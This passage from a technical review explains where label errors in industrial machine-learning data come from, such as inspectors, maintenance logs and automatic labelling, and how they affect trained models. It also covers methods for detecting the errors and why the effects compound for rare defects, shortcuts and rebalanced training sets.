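In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), Drury and Sinclair found that an early inspection machine located most faults but was less consistent than human inspectors at deciding which were acceptable. This suggests having a machine search and a person judge, though the machine was only a prototype.

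More recent detectors sometimes reveal errors in their own data. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of a detector's apparent false alarms were real but subtle defects in images that inspectors had labelled "good". It recommends changing the inspection specification to include such borderline defects, so some of these labels may have been correct under the old specification. The developers also had an interest in deciding that their detector was right.

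### Maintenance records

Companies that want to predict failures usually take their labels from maintenance records, which show when someone repaired a machine but seldom when the fault began. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) explains that researchers therefore label data by the time left before failure and choose the boundary between "healthy" and "unhealthy" somewhat arbitrarily.

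Lin and colleagues label the 100 flights before each documented fault as "warning". If the symptoms of a fault appear only 30 flights before it, the other 70 warning flights look normal, and their labels are wrong for a model that is supposed to recognise symptoms. Early symptoms are unlikely to appear in flights labelled "normal", because Lin and colleagues leave out all non-warning flights from 500 before a fault to 50 after it. They say that operational maintenance experience supports these limits.

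*A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (2022) labels flights of small aircraft by comparing the flight date with the maintenance date, but no single period before maintenance suits every fault. The failures include gradual ones, such as a worn gasket, and sudden ones, such as damage from a bird strike. Flights before a bird strike contain no sign of the damage.

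Repair records also differ from failure records. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) describes cash machine research that treated a maintenance ticket as the sign of a failure, which would miss any failure that nobody reported. Another project used records of 584 engine bleed valve removals and aimed to reduce unnecessary removals. If engineers count every removal as a failure, the unnecessary ones become false examples of faulty valves.

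Wind turbine maintenance records contain several of these problems. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,316 work orders from 280 turbines. The code for the affected system was missing from 1,251 of them (7.7%). One order for new brake pads on the drive train listed the system as "Hydraulic Systems". Some equipment was replaced because it had reached an age limit, not because it had failed. Some orders only recommended or planned work, without confirming that it was done.

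The team selected orders that technicians had filed as "corrective" or "predictive" maintenance. A large language model then read the written descriptions and changed the maintenance type in 24.5% of the orders, for example from corrective work to inspection or routine servicing. One of the researchers checked a sample of 800 orders, 174 of which the model had switched to another named type. He approved 113 of those changes, so at least 14% of the sampled orders had been filed under the wrong type.

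That figure depends partly on definitions, because the study used six maintenance types and the selected records had only two. It also excludes repairs that technicians had wrongly filed as routine servicing, because the team didn't select those orders. The written descriptions didn't support the other 61 changes, or 7.6% of the sample. Some of these changes may have replaced a correct label with a wrong one, although the software accepted only the model's high-confidence changes.

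Some maintenance log entries don't describe maintenance. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) found typing errors and invalid codes in a vehicle fleet's records, as well as entries about installing or testing the monitoring system. If engineers count every entry as a repair, the test entries will falsely indicate faults.

### Convenient codes and inconsistent terms

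People recording the cause of a problem may choose one that saves time or avoids blame. Brintrup and colleagues describe an engineering company that asked workers to select the cause of each production stoppage from a list that included operator error, missing tools, machine breakdown and random stoppage. The workers almost never chose operator error. They found the task time-consuming and said that "random stoppage" was often the default. The company might have responded to these records by buying more tools, which would not have prevented the operators' mistakes.

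The data then also looks imbalanced, though the real causes may not be. Giving extra weight to the few "operator error" records would not recover the cases that workers filed under another cause.

Even careful experts can use different words for the same thing. In *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models*, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) examined Factorynet, a collection of 10,160 industrial images with labels from people and websites. It had 6,426 distinct labels, including both "PPE" and "Personal Protective Equipment", and both "tape dispenser" and "tape dispensor". A model would treat each variant as a separate class. Other labels were wrong, such as "nails" for a picture of flat-head screws.

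Mahjourian and Nguyen grouped similar labels using a model that compares images and text, which reduced the number of labels from 6,426 to 408. The grouping introduced some new errors. For example, the group "Padlocks" also contains "Bicycle rear derailleur hangers", which hold a bicycle's gear mechanism. The reduction in labels is not an error rate, because many of the original labels were correct and some of the merged ones are wrong.

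Experts also disagree about boundaries, such as where a scratch becomes a crack or how far a defect extends. In object detection, where labels include a box around each object, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, misplaced boxes and boxes with the wrong class, and assigns a probability to each correction. Majority voting among annotators can remove occasional mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share.

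### Errors in reference databases

Engineers can avoid manual labelling by calculating labels from a database, but the labels then contain the database's errors. For example, Bougacha and colleagues had to correct an open database of runway corners for the LARD images. Its errors were a few metres, but could be larger when an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite image was misaligned.

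The map services and flight simulators that produced the images place the same coordinates at slightly different points on the ground, so coordinates for a runway corner that are correct in one source can be wrong in another. The team therefore made a separate set of coordinates for each source instead of correcting the database once. They rendered a view from directly above each end of a runway, trained a detector to find the striped markings there, and converted the positions of the corners in the image back into coordinates.

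The resulting label error, measured in pixels, grows as the aircraft nears the runway. The images are 1,024 pixels wide, and the team's example settings use a 60° field of view. At 6,000 metres, one pixel covers about 6.8 metres, so a three-metre error in a corner's position shifts its label by less than half a pixel. At 280 metres, one pixel covers about 0.32 metres, and the same error shifts the label by more than nine pixels. The labels would be worst just before landing, when the aircraft most needs an accurate position.

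### Automatic labelling

Models increasingly label large data sets. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MMIOC-1M, a collection of more than a million samples covering 351 kinds of industrial defect. Experts labelled 15% of the samples in detail. Two detection models, each trained on 20% of the samples, proposed boxes and classes for the others. A filter merged the proposals, experts corrected some of them, and the team repeated the process.

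To check the result, Zhang and colleagues drew 6,000 of the automatically labelled images at random and had three industrial inspection experts label them again. They measured agreement on the class of defect with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which the two labels agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.972. With 351 classes chance agreement is very low, so the experts and the models disagreed on roughly 3% of the classes. If that rate held for all the automatic labels, about 25,000 would name a class that an expert would dispute.

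Agreement on the boxes was even higher, which is suspicious. Precision was 0.998 and recall was 0.997, counting two boxes as matching only if their overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was at least 0.95. Moving the box around a 20-by-20-pixel defect by one pixel reduces the overlap to 380/420, or about 0.90, which fails the test. Most defects in the collection are small, and people who draw boxes independently would rarely agree that closely.

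A likely explanation is that the experts saw the automatic boxes and corrected only clear mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they did. If they did, the check would show that the labels looked acceptable to experts, which is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

The check could also miss problems in individual classes. A sample of 6,000 contains an average of 17 images per kind of defect, too few to reliably find a class with, say, 5% wrong labels. The team compared box quality across 29 industrial settings and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), but this does not prove that the quality is the same, and the comparison did not cover the class labels.

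### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent errors

Researchers classify label errors by whether the chance of a mistake is the same for every example, depends only on the true label, or also depends on the input, such as a photograph.

| Type of error | Chance of a wrong label | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ρ, the same for all examples | A technician mistypes a work-order code and happens to enter another valid one |
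| Class-dependent | ρ(y), different for each class | Workers record operator errors as random stoppages but record machine breakdowns correctly |
| Input-dependent | ρ(x, y), different for each example | An inspector misses short cracks more often than long ones |

Purely random errors are probably uncommon in industry, because most of the causes described here follow a pattern. Even the typing error is random only if people are equally likely to mistype every code. The foundry's wrong clock affects all castings in the same way, but it mislabels about 99% of the cracked ones and 1% of the sound ones, so the errors depend on the class.

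The apparent type of error can also depend on how finely the parts are grouped. See's results give one error rate for defective parts and another for acceptable ones, so the errors look class-dependent. But the rate for defective parts can be an average over easy and difficult defects, as the FAA's measurements of crack length show. An engineer who assumed every crack had the same 30% chance of being missed would overestimate the errors on long cracks and underestimate them on short ones.

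### Measured error rates

Measuring an error rate requires comparing the labels with a more reliable reference. The results in this table are based on different kinds of reference.

| Labels | Measured errors | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' verdicts on nuclear-weapon parts | 15% of defective parts accepted; 35% of acceptable parts rejected | 82 inspectors examined 140 parts |
| Airline inspectors' verdicts on tie-clips | 30% of cracked clips missed; 4% of other clips flagged | Comparison with an eddy-current test |
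| Types of wind turbine maintenance | At least 14% wrong | A model proposed changes and a researcher checked 800 orders against their descriptions |
| Automatic labels for industrial defects | About 3% disputed | Three experts labelled 6,000 images again |

The tie-clip figures have the strongest basis, because the inspectors' verdicts were compared with a physical measurement. These figures and those for weapon parts describe how inspectors performed in tests. They would equal the error rates in a training set only if its labels were similar verdicts, used without a second check. The wind turbine and defect figures come from actual data sets, but the labels were compared with another person's judgement, which in the wind turbine study was based only on the written description.

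The 3% for automatic labels does not show that models label more accurately than inspectors, because experts had corrected some of those labels before the check and the images mostly came from collections of known defects. Identifying the type of defect in a picture is also a different task from noticing a small crack on an aircraft.

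## What do wrong labels do to a model, and can they be found?

Wrong labels change the probabilities that a model learns. A few random errors in a large data set usually do little harm. Errors that mostly go one way, such as cracked parts labelled as sound, make the model miss more faults at the usual threshold. A large network can memorise individual errors. Software can find many wrong labels because they differ from the labels of similar examples, but it can't find errors that people make consistently.

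### The score a model learns

Suppose the foundry's inspectors label a share a of the cracked castings as sound and a share b of the sound castings as cracked. Take all the castings whose photographs look a certain way, and let p be the share of them that really are cracked. The share with the label "cracked" is then

(1 − a) · p + b · (1 − p) = (1 − a − b) · p + b.

A model that fits the labels as well as possible gives these photographs a score equal to that share. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same formula for error rates that vary between inputs.

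If a is 25% and b is 1%, the score is 0.74p + 0.01. The 25% is realistic, since Baitieva and colleagues cite research in which human operators missed up to a quarter of certain types of defect.

| True probability of a crack | 0% | 10% | 50% | 66% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 1% | 8.4% | 38% | 50% | 75% |

A casting's score reaches 50% only when its true crack probability is at least 0.49/0.74, or about 66%, so a casting with a 60% chance of being cracked passes.

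The few sound castings labelled "cracked" matter more at low thresholds, such as the 0.99% that suits a foundry where a missed crack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. No score falls below 1%, so at that threshold the model rejects every casting. Engineers who know a and b can recover the true probability with

p = (score − b) / (1 − a − b),

or move the threshold to 0.74 × 0.0099 + 0.01, about 1.7%.

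The correction works only if a and b add up to less than 1. When the foundry's camera clock was two seconds off, each photograph got the verdict on a neighbouring casting, so a was 99% and b was 1%. The formula then gives every photograph a score of 1%, and the labels contain no information about what a crack looks like.

If a and b are the same for every casting and add up to less than 1, a higher true probability always leads to a higher score, so the errors don't change how an ideal model ranks the castings. But they narrow the range of scores, here from 100 points to 74, so a model needs more data to learn the ranking equally well.

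### Equal error rates

When both error rates have the same value e, the formula becomes

score − ½ = (1 − 2e) · (p − ½).

If e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so the score is above 50% exactly when the true probability is. For example, with e at 20%, a true probability of 60% gives a score of 56%, and 40% gives 44%. Menon and colleagues proved that this holds even if e varies between photographs, as long as each photograph's e is below one half and is the same whether the casting is cracked or sound.

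Only the 50% threshold has this property. To apply any other threshold t to the true probability, engineers have to compare the score with t + e(1 − 2t). With e at 5%, the foundry's threshold of 0.99% becomes 5.9%. If e varies between photographs, the right threshold varies too.

The result also assumes a very flexible model and unlimited data. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier proof that with linear models and common loss functions, even random label errors can reduce a classifier to guessing. For flexible models, they calculated an upper limit on how much imperfect training on mislabelled data can increase errors on the true labels. This limit grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the label error rate. The factor is about 1.1 when 5% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are.

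*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) offers another way to understand why a few random errors do little harm. Reversing 5% of the labels at random has the same effect as choosing 10% of them and replacing each with the result of a coin toss, because half of the coin tosses give the right label anyway. On average, the training program then minimises

0.9 · (loss on the true labels) + 0.1 · (loss on coin-toss labels).

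The coin-toss part is lowest when every score is 0.5, so it penalises confident scores. Engineers often add a similar penalty on purpose to prevent overfitting.

### Errors that depend on the photograph

Inspectors miss some cracks more often than others, and a model trained on their labels learns these errors as if they were correct. Suppose inspectors overlook 70% of short cracks and 5% of long ones, and reject 1% of sound castings. A photograph that definitely shows a short crack then gets a score of 30%. If a dark stain means a 40% chance of a long crack, castings with the stain get a score of about 39%. The casting with the short crack therefore ranks below the stained ones, and a threshold low enough to catch it also flags all of them.

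Menon and colleagues proved that label errors leave the ranking unchanged if they are most common in doubtful cases and become rarer as cases become clearer, provided the difference between the two error rates also meets a certain condition. An inspector who hesitates over faint marks may make errors of this kind, but one who never checks the inside of a flange does not. The airline inspectors in the FAA's tests had more trouble finding cracks than judging them, so industrial errors may often be the harmful kind.

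### How networks memorise wrong labels

The formulas describe a model that gives similar photographs similar scores. A large network can go further and learn the labels of individual photographs.

Suppose 100 photographs show similar scratches on sound castings, and an inspector has labelled five of them "cracked". Early in training, the network gives all 100 about the same predicted probability of a crack. The 95 correct labels lower it and the five wrong ones raise it, until it settles at 5%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so it is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, for each correct label and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, for each wrong one.

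At this point the network classifies all 100 castings correctly, and the wrong labels are easy to recognise by their high loss. But the five wrong labels account for about three quarters of the group's total loss, so further training can lower the loss most by fitting them. To fit them, the network has to use details that set those five photographs apart, such as a speck of dust. Once it has learned the wrong labels in this way, which researchers call memorisation, the loss on them is as low as on the right ones.

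Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared two ways of using the loss to find wrong labels in motion-sensor recordings of people's activities. They changed 20% of the labels at random, trained a network, and flagged the 20% of examples with the highest loss. They missed 34% of the wrong labels when they used the loss at the end of training, but only 5% when they used the average loss over all of training. This suggests that the network fitted many wrong labels late in training.

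Two common techniques rely on this order of learning. Early stopping ends training before the network memorises the wrong labels. Small-loss selection trains the network only on examples whose loss is currently low. Co-teaching, a well-known version of small-loss selection, uses two networks, each of which learns from the examples that have a low loss in the other.

Both techniques have drawbacks. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* that a network stopped early may recognise that a product is defective but not mark the defective area precisely, because it learns such fine detail late. Small-loss selection also discards correct examples that are hard to learn. Neither technique helps against a consistent error. If inspectors label all 100 scratched castings "cracked", the network learns that pattern first, and the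 loss on those labels soon becomes low.

### Defective parts among the "normal" images

One-class anomaly detectors learn only from images that are supposed to be normal, so if a defective image is included by mistake, they learn to treat its defect as normal. PatchCore, for example, stores patches from normal images and scores a new patch by its distance to the closest stored one. Suppose ordinary patches score 1, cracked patches score 3 and the threshold is 2. If patches from one cracked casting are stored, a new crack at a distance of 1.5 from the closest of them scores 1.5, and the detector misses it. Cracks that look different still score 3 and are detected.

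Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect on 15 products from three data sets. They replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the normal training images with defective images from the test set and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the AUROC (%) of four of the detectors.

| Detector | No defective images | 4% | 8% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 89.2 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 |
| RD4AD | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
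| SimpleNet | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| InReaCh | 71.6 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 |

At the highest level, PatchCore lost 4.5 points and SimpleNet 11.6. The difference probably comes from how they learn. SimpleNet adds random noise to the features of normal images and trains a classifier to separate the altered features from the originals, so a defective image labelled as normal trains the classifier to accept that kind of defect. In PatchCore, such an image affects only the scores of similar patches.

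The practical loss was larger than it appears from the AUROC. The share of sound parts that the model could clear while missing no more than 2% of defective ones fell from 37.0% to 26.8% for PatchCore and from 25.7% to 14.0% for SimpleNet.

Some results are odd. InReaCh, which keeps only patches that recur across many training images, improved by seven points when the training set contained defects. PatchCore's AUROC fell slightly at 4%, but the share of defects it caught with 2% false alarms rose from 56.9% to 87.1%. Baitieva and colleagues say this needs further investigation. One possible cause is that taking defective images from the test set changed the test itself. The comparison between 4% and 16% is safer and gives the methods the same order, with PatchCore losing 2.6 points and SimpleNet 7.4.

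Safarov and colleagues designed a detector for contaminated training sets. A defective patch is hard to spot in a memory that holds every training patch, because it matches its own copy at a distance of zero. They therefore draw 100 random memories, each with a tenth of the patches, and average each patch's distance to its nearest match. A unique cracked patch is missing from about nine in ten memories, so with the distances above its average score is about 2.7. An ordinary patch has many close counterparts, so its score stays near 1.

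They train a network to reproduce these averaged scores, then continue training it only on images with low scores, starting with those below the median and gradually admitting more. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.2% on MVTec AD when 40% of the training images were defective. That is a strong result, but the benchmark is easy, and the method assumes that most images are normal and that defects differ from one another. If 50 castings have the same defect in the same place, only about one random memory in 200 will contain none of those castings.

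### Why 5% random errors did little harm

Zhang and colleagues, who built the MMIOC-1M collection of industrial defects, added 5% random label errors to the training data of their own defect detector. Its average precision fell by only 0.006, which is 0.6 points out of 100 if the scale ran from 0 to 1. With 4% wrong labels, PatchCore and SimpleNet lost 1.9 and 4.2 points respectively. Their headline figures are much worse, but those were measured with 16% wrong labels.

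The direction of the errors probably explains much of the remaining gap. In the contamination experiment, every wrong label marked a defective product as normal, whereas random errors among many classes go in all directions. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) defines symmetric errors as ones spread evenly over the wrong classes, so each receives e/(K − 1), where e is the error rate and K the number of classes. With 351 kinds of defect and a 5% error rate, an ideal model would give the right class a score of 95% and each wrong class about 0.014%.

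The effect of wrong labels also depends on the amount of data. MMIOC-1M averages about 2,800 samples per defect type, so roughly 2,700 correct labels outweigh 140 wrong ones. A one-class detector trains only on images labelled as normal, so it has no correctly labelled defects to offset a defect labelled as normal.

The two experiments also measured performance differently, and a change in AUROC does not correspond to an equal change in average precision. Detection models had produced most of the original MMIOC-1M labels, so some were probably wrong, and the detector may have already lost some performance before Zhang and colleagues added errors. Their result suggests that a large detector tolerates a few random errors, but factories should not treat it as a general limit for labelling errors. If all 5% had been one kind of crack labelled as a scratch, the average over 351 classes might have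 changed just as little while the detector lost the ability to recognise that kind of crack.

### Confident learning

Most methods for finding wrong labels train a model and look for labels that differ from its predictions. Confident learning, published in 2021, also estimates how many labels are wrong.

One method for finding wrong labels starts with cross-validation. Engineers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five models, each leaving out a different part. Every photograph then gets a prediction from the one model that did not train on it and so could not have memorised its label.

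Next, they set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class for the examples labelled with it. Suppose this average is 60% for photographs labelled "cracked" and 98% for those labelled "sound". A photograph counts as confidently cracked if its crack probability is above 60%, and as confidently sound if its probability of being sound is above 98%. A photograph that meets neither threshold isn't counted. If an example exceeds the thresholds of several classes, it is assigned to the one with the highest probability.

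Separate thresholds for each class are useful because models are often less certain about some classes than others. With a single threshold of 98%, few photographs would count as cracked.

The engineers then count the photographs with each combination of recorded label and confident class. Suppose that among 9,900 photographs labelled "sound", 9,000 are confidently sound and 18 are confidently cracked. Scaling up to all 9,900 gives an estimate of 18/9,018 × 9,900, or about 20 wrong labels. The "prune by class" variant flags the 20 photographs labelled "sound" with the lowest predicted probability of being sound, and an inspector can then check them again.

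### How many errors the methods find

Pickler and colleagues compared confident learning with methods based on the loss. For each data set, they flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and assumed that an expert would correct every flagged error. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that remained. The last column shows the results for a method that averages the network's predicted probabilities over all of training. It flags the examples where the most probable other class exceeds the recorded class by the largest margin on a logarithmic scale.

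| Data set and type of error | Wrong labels | Random choice | Final loss | Average loss | Confident learning (prune by class) | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), random errors | 20% | 80 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| The same, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 80 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 33.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, errors made by people | 9% | 91 | 33.9 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
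| Clothing (Clothing1M), real errors | 38% | 62 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Food (Food-101N), real errors | 19% | 81 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 44.7 | 35.1 |
| Electric motors (Sensorless Drive), random errors | 20% | 80 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 19.1 | 0.6 |

Averaging predictions was the most reliable method across the benchmark, although others did better on some data sets. Confident learning mostly did worse than simpler methods, even when Pickler and colleagues used it to determine how many examples to flag. Cross-validation may be part of the reason, because each model trains on less data and predictions from different models may not be comparable. It also takes several times as much computing and did not consistently help other methods either.

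The most useful finding for industry is that real labelling errors are harder to find than artificial ones. The best method missed 1% to 7% of the artificial errors in the table, but 23% to 35% of the real ones. People tend to confuse things that look alike, so their errors stand out less from the rest of the data than random ones do. On the food pictures, an expert who rechecked 19% of the images would lower the error rate from 18.5% to about 6.5%.

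Even these figures are optimistic for a factory, because it doesn't know how many of its labels are wrong and its experts also make mistakes when they recheck them.

### Errors in sequences

Some labels are wrong only because of their place in a sequence. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied videos of gallbladder operations in which every frame is labelled with the phase of surgery. They trained a model on one set of videos, saved a copy after each pass through the data, and averaged the copies' loss on frames from other videos. In ten test videos they gave some segments the wrong phase label, and in ten others they swapped two phases.

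Average loss ranked wrongly labelled frames above correct ones with an AUROC of 92.0%, but its AUROC was only 78.5% for swapped phases. A network that processed each frame separately detected the swaps little better than chance, because every frame still matched its label. Factory data can have the same problem when someone records the steps of a repair in the wrong order.

Alwis and colleagues warn that a high loss does not prove that a label is wrong, because ambiguous images, rare phases and unusual but genuine procedures also have high losses. They therefore use the score to decide which labels a person should review first.

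### Errors in boxes and outlines

In object detection, a common labelling error is a missing bounding box. Since there is no label to check, someone has to search the whole image or use a detector to suggest objects that the annotators overlooked.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used street-scene dataset for automated driving. They had several people mark and check every pedestrian in 1,497 images, with an average of 48 answers for each box, and compared the result with the 896 original pedestrian boxes. Counting only clear cases, they found 97 pedestrians without a box and 109 whose boxes fitted badly. These errors made up at least 18% of the combined total of original labels and errors. Looser criteria raised the share to 49%, but that includes pedestrians who appear very small and areas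 that KITTI's makers had deliberately left out.

They next tested how many of these errors software could find. Under criteria between the two extremes, there were 330 errors. One standard detector's predictions included 186 of them, and another's included 260. The method can't find pedestrians that the detector misses, and under looser criteria up to 66% of the errors remained.

Correcting the labels also introduced errors. In the quickest procedure, 11 people answered the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" for each box, which took about 38 seconds of work in total. This added several hundred errors, more than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing gave better labels but took longer. A factory could therefore make its labels worse by hiring inexperienced people to recheck them.

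In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find wrong labels. They deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added labels where there was no object. The network received the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions, and learned to mark the alterations.

In Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, it found 95.8% of the artificial errors, and 40% of its suggestions were right. It found 70.4% of 459 real errors, but only 6.6% of its suggestions were right, so a reviewer would have to check about 15 suggestions for each real error. The 70.4% is probably too high, because the list of real errors came from reviewing suggestions by this method and one competitor, and so leaves out any error that both missed. The 6.6% may be too low, because some suggestions counted as false could have been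 real errors that nobody had confirmed.

### When there is no disagreement to detect

All of these methods depend on some disagreement between a label and a model's prediction. If the foundry's inspectors never notice cracks shorter than 2 mm, every photograph of such a crack has the label "sound". A model trained on them predicts "sound" with confidence, the loss is low throughout training, and confident learning finds no error. In a less extreme example, one class in Clothing1M had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most methods did no better there than choosing at random.

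*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that the data doesn't reveal how common the errors are without further assumptions. Suppose three quarters of the castings with a certain mark are labelled "cracked". All of them may be cracked, with inspectors missing a quarter, or the inspectors may always be right and a quarter of the castings may be sound. The photographs and labels are identical in both cases. Zhang, Tian and Li can estimate the error rates by assuming that errors depend only on the true class and that a particular formula relates the classes to one another. The foundry would have to justify both assumptions, and the first is wrong if inspectors miss short cracks more often than long ones.

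The foundry therefore needs a measurement that does not depend on the inspectors' eyes, such as an X-ray or an eddy-current test. Checking a few castings that passed inspection is not enough. Suppose 100 of 10,000 castings are cracked, and inspectors miss 25% of the cracked ones (a) and label 1% of the sound ones as cracked (b). Only 25 of the 9,826 castings labelled "sound" are then cracked. A random check of 300 of them would find no cracks about 47% of the time, and the foundry would have to test nearly 1,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

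Starting from the cracked castings is more efficient. If the foundry X-rays a whole production run of 10,000 and finds 100 cracks, it can look up how many of those castings the inspectors had passed. With 100 cracks, the estimate of a has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The inspectors' verdicts on the other castings give b. If the inspectors' error rate depends on crack length, the foundry needs a separate estimate for each range of lengths, and 100 cracks may be too few for that.

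## What happens when the three sources occur together?

When the three sources occur together, their effects compound. If cracks are rare, inspection errors can make most of the "cracked" labels wrong, even at an error rate that would do little harm if cracked and sound castings were equally common. If some of the castings are also made of a rare alloy, the data may contain no correctly labelled cracks in that alloy. The remedies also interfere with one another, because software has trouble telling a wrong label from a rare case.

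### Label errors in a rare class

Suppose again that inspectors miss 25 of the foundry's 100 cracked castings and wrongly flag 99 (1%) of its 9,900 sound ones.

| | Labelled "cracked" | Labelled "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 174 | 9,826 | 10,000 |

Only 124 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or 1.24%. But 99 of the 174 photographs labelled "cracked", or 57%, show sound castings.

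If half the castings were cracked, the same inspectors would mislabel 13% of all castings, ten times as many, but only 50 of the 3,800 "cracked" labels (1.3%) would be wrong. If one casting in 1,000 were cracked, about 93% of the "cracked" labels would be wrong. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a rare class's labels.

Wrong labels can also lead to a bad choice of threshold. Suppose the foundry wants to catch 95% of cracks and picks the threshold at which the model flags 95% of the castings labelled "cracked", or 165 of 174. Only 75 of the 174 are really cracked, so the model also flags at least 90 of the 99 sound ones. If those 99 are typical of sound castings, the model will flag about 91% of all sound castings. Zhang, Tian and Li cite earlier research in which ignoring label errors similarly made a limit on one kind of mistake stricter than intended, and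 so increased the other kind.

The rarity of defects can also cause labelling errors. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022), which covers the inspection of logos printed on Philips shavers, warns that tired inspectors are more likely to miss defects when defects are scarce. A factory that improves its process may therefore collect fewer examples of defects and label them less accurately.

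### Rare faults in rare conditions

Now suppose 2% of the photographs show bronze castings and the rest aluminium, with the same crack rate and the same inspectors. The expected number of correctly labelled bronze cracks is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.5.

The data contains about two cracked bronze castings, so one missed label would halve the number of correctly labelled examples. There is a 22% chance that the data contains no correctly labelled bronze crack. The inspectors will also wrongly label about two of the 198 sound bronze castings as cracked, so most of the bronze castings labelled "cracked" will probably be sound.

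The usual overall figures don't show this problem. The data includes 200 bronze castings and 100 cracked castings, and nearly 99% of the labels are right. Even a count of which combinations appear in the data would treat cracked bronze as covered if it had one example. To find the problem, engineers have to count the correctly labelled examples of each fault in each condition. Collecting more data at random would be slow, since the foundry would have to photograph about 670,000 castings to get 100 correctly labelled examples of cracked bronze.

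The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally good with both alloys, which is optimistic if they learned on aluminium. Widening the operational design domain (ODD) often adds cases that are hard to label. According to *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023), annotators of surface defects are inconsistent about faint features and defect edges, partly because the defect and its background are often the same material with similar colours. Dim light or a darker alloy would probably make more cracks look faint. If the inspectors missed half of the bronze cracks, only one correctly labelled example would remain on average.

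### How label errors strengthen shortcuts

Label errors can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. Suppose the foundry has 500 photographs of cracked castings and 500 of sound ones. The inspector photographed 95% of the cracked castings on a blue mat and 95% of the sound ones on the conveyor belt. A model that relies only on the mat gets 50 photographs wrong and has to memorise them to fit the data, while a model that recognises cracks doesn't have to memorise any.

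If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the model that recognises cracks has to memorise 100 wrong labels. The model that uses the mat has to memorise 140: 95 typical photographs with wrong labels and 45 unusual ones with correct labels. Its disadvantage has shrunk from 50 photographs to 40, and with 30% wrong labels it would be only 20. In general the difference is

n · (1 − γ) · (1 − 2η),

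where n is the number of photographs, γ the share in which the shortcut gives the right answer, and η the share of wrong labels.

Qiao and Low (2024) proved in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that this term helps determine which solution training finds for a linear model with more parameters than examples. Training favours the solution with the smallest parameters, and the shortcut is usually the simpler feature. The smaller the difference in how much the two solutions must memorise, the more likely training is to settle on the shortcut. Because this difference grows with n, more data helps even if the error rate stays the same.

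They also reversed 10% of the labels in Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. In a similar test on hair colour in portraits, it fell from 88.1% to 63.1%. These losses occurred even though training had been rebalanced to give all four combinations equal weight.

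### Rebalancing copies wrong labels

To balance its 174 "cracked" photographs against 9,826 "sound" ones, the foundry would have to use each "cracked" photograph about 56 times. That would also copy the 99 wrong "cracked" labels 56 times, raising the share of wrong labels in the training set from 1.24% to about 29%.

The damage is greatest for sound parts that inspectors sometimes mistake for cracked ones. Suppose they wrongly flag 2% of scratched castings. A model trained on the original labels gives such castings a score of 2%. After duplication, the odds are 56 times as high,

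(2/98) × 56 ≈ 1.15,

which is a score of about 53%. At the usual 50% threshold, the model now flags every scratched casting, although the inspectors were right about 98% of them.

Methods that give extra weight to examples with a high loss have the same problem, because mislabelled examples also have a high loss. Group DRO, for example, gives more weight to the group of examples on which the model currently has the highest loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 52.2% after they reversed 30% of the labels.

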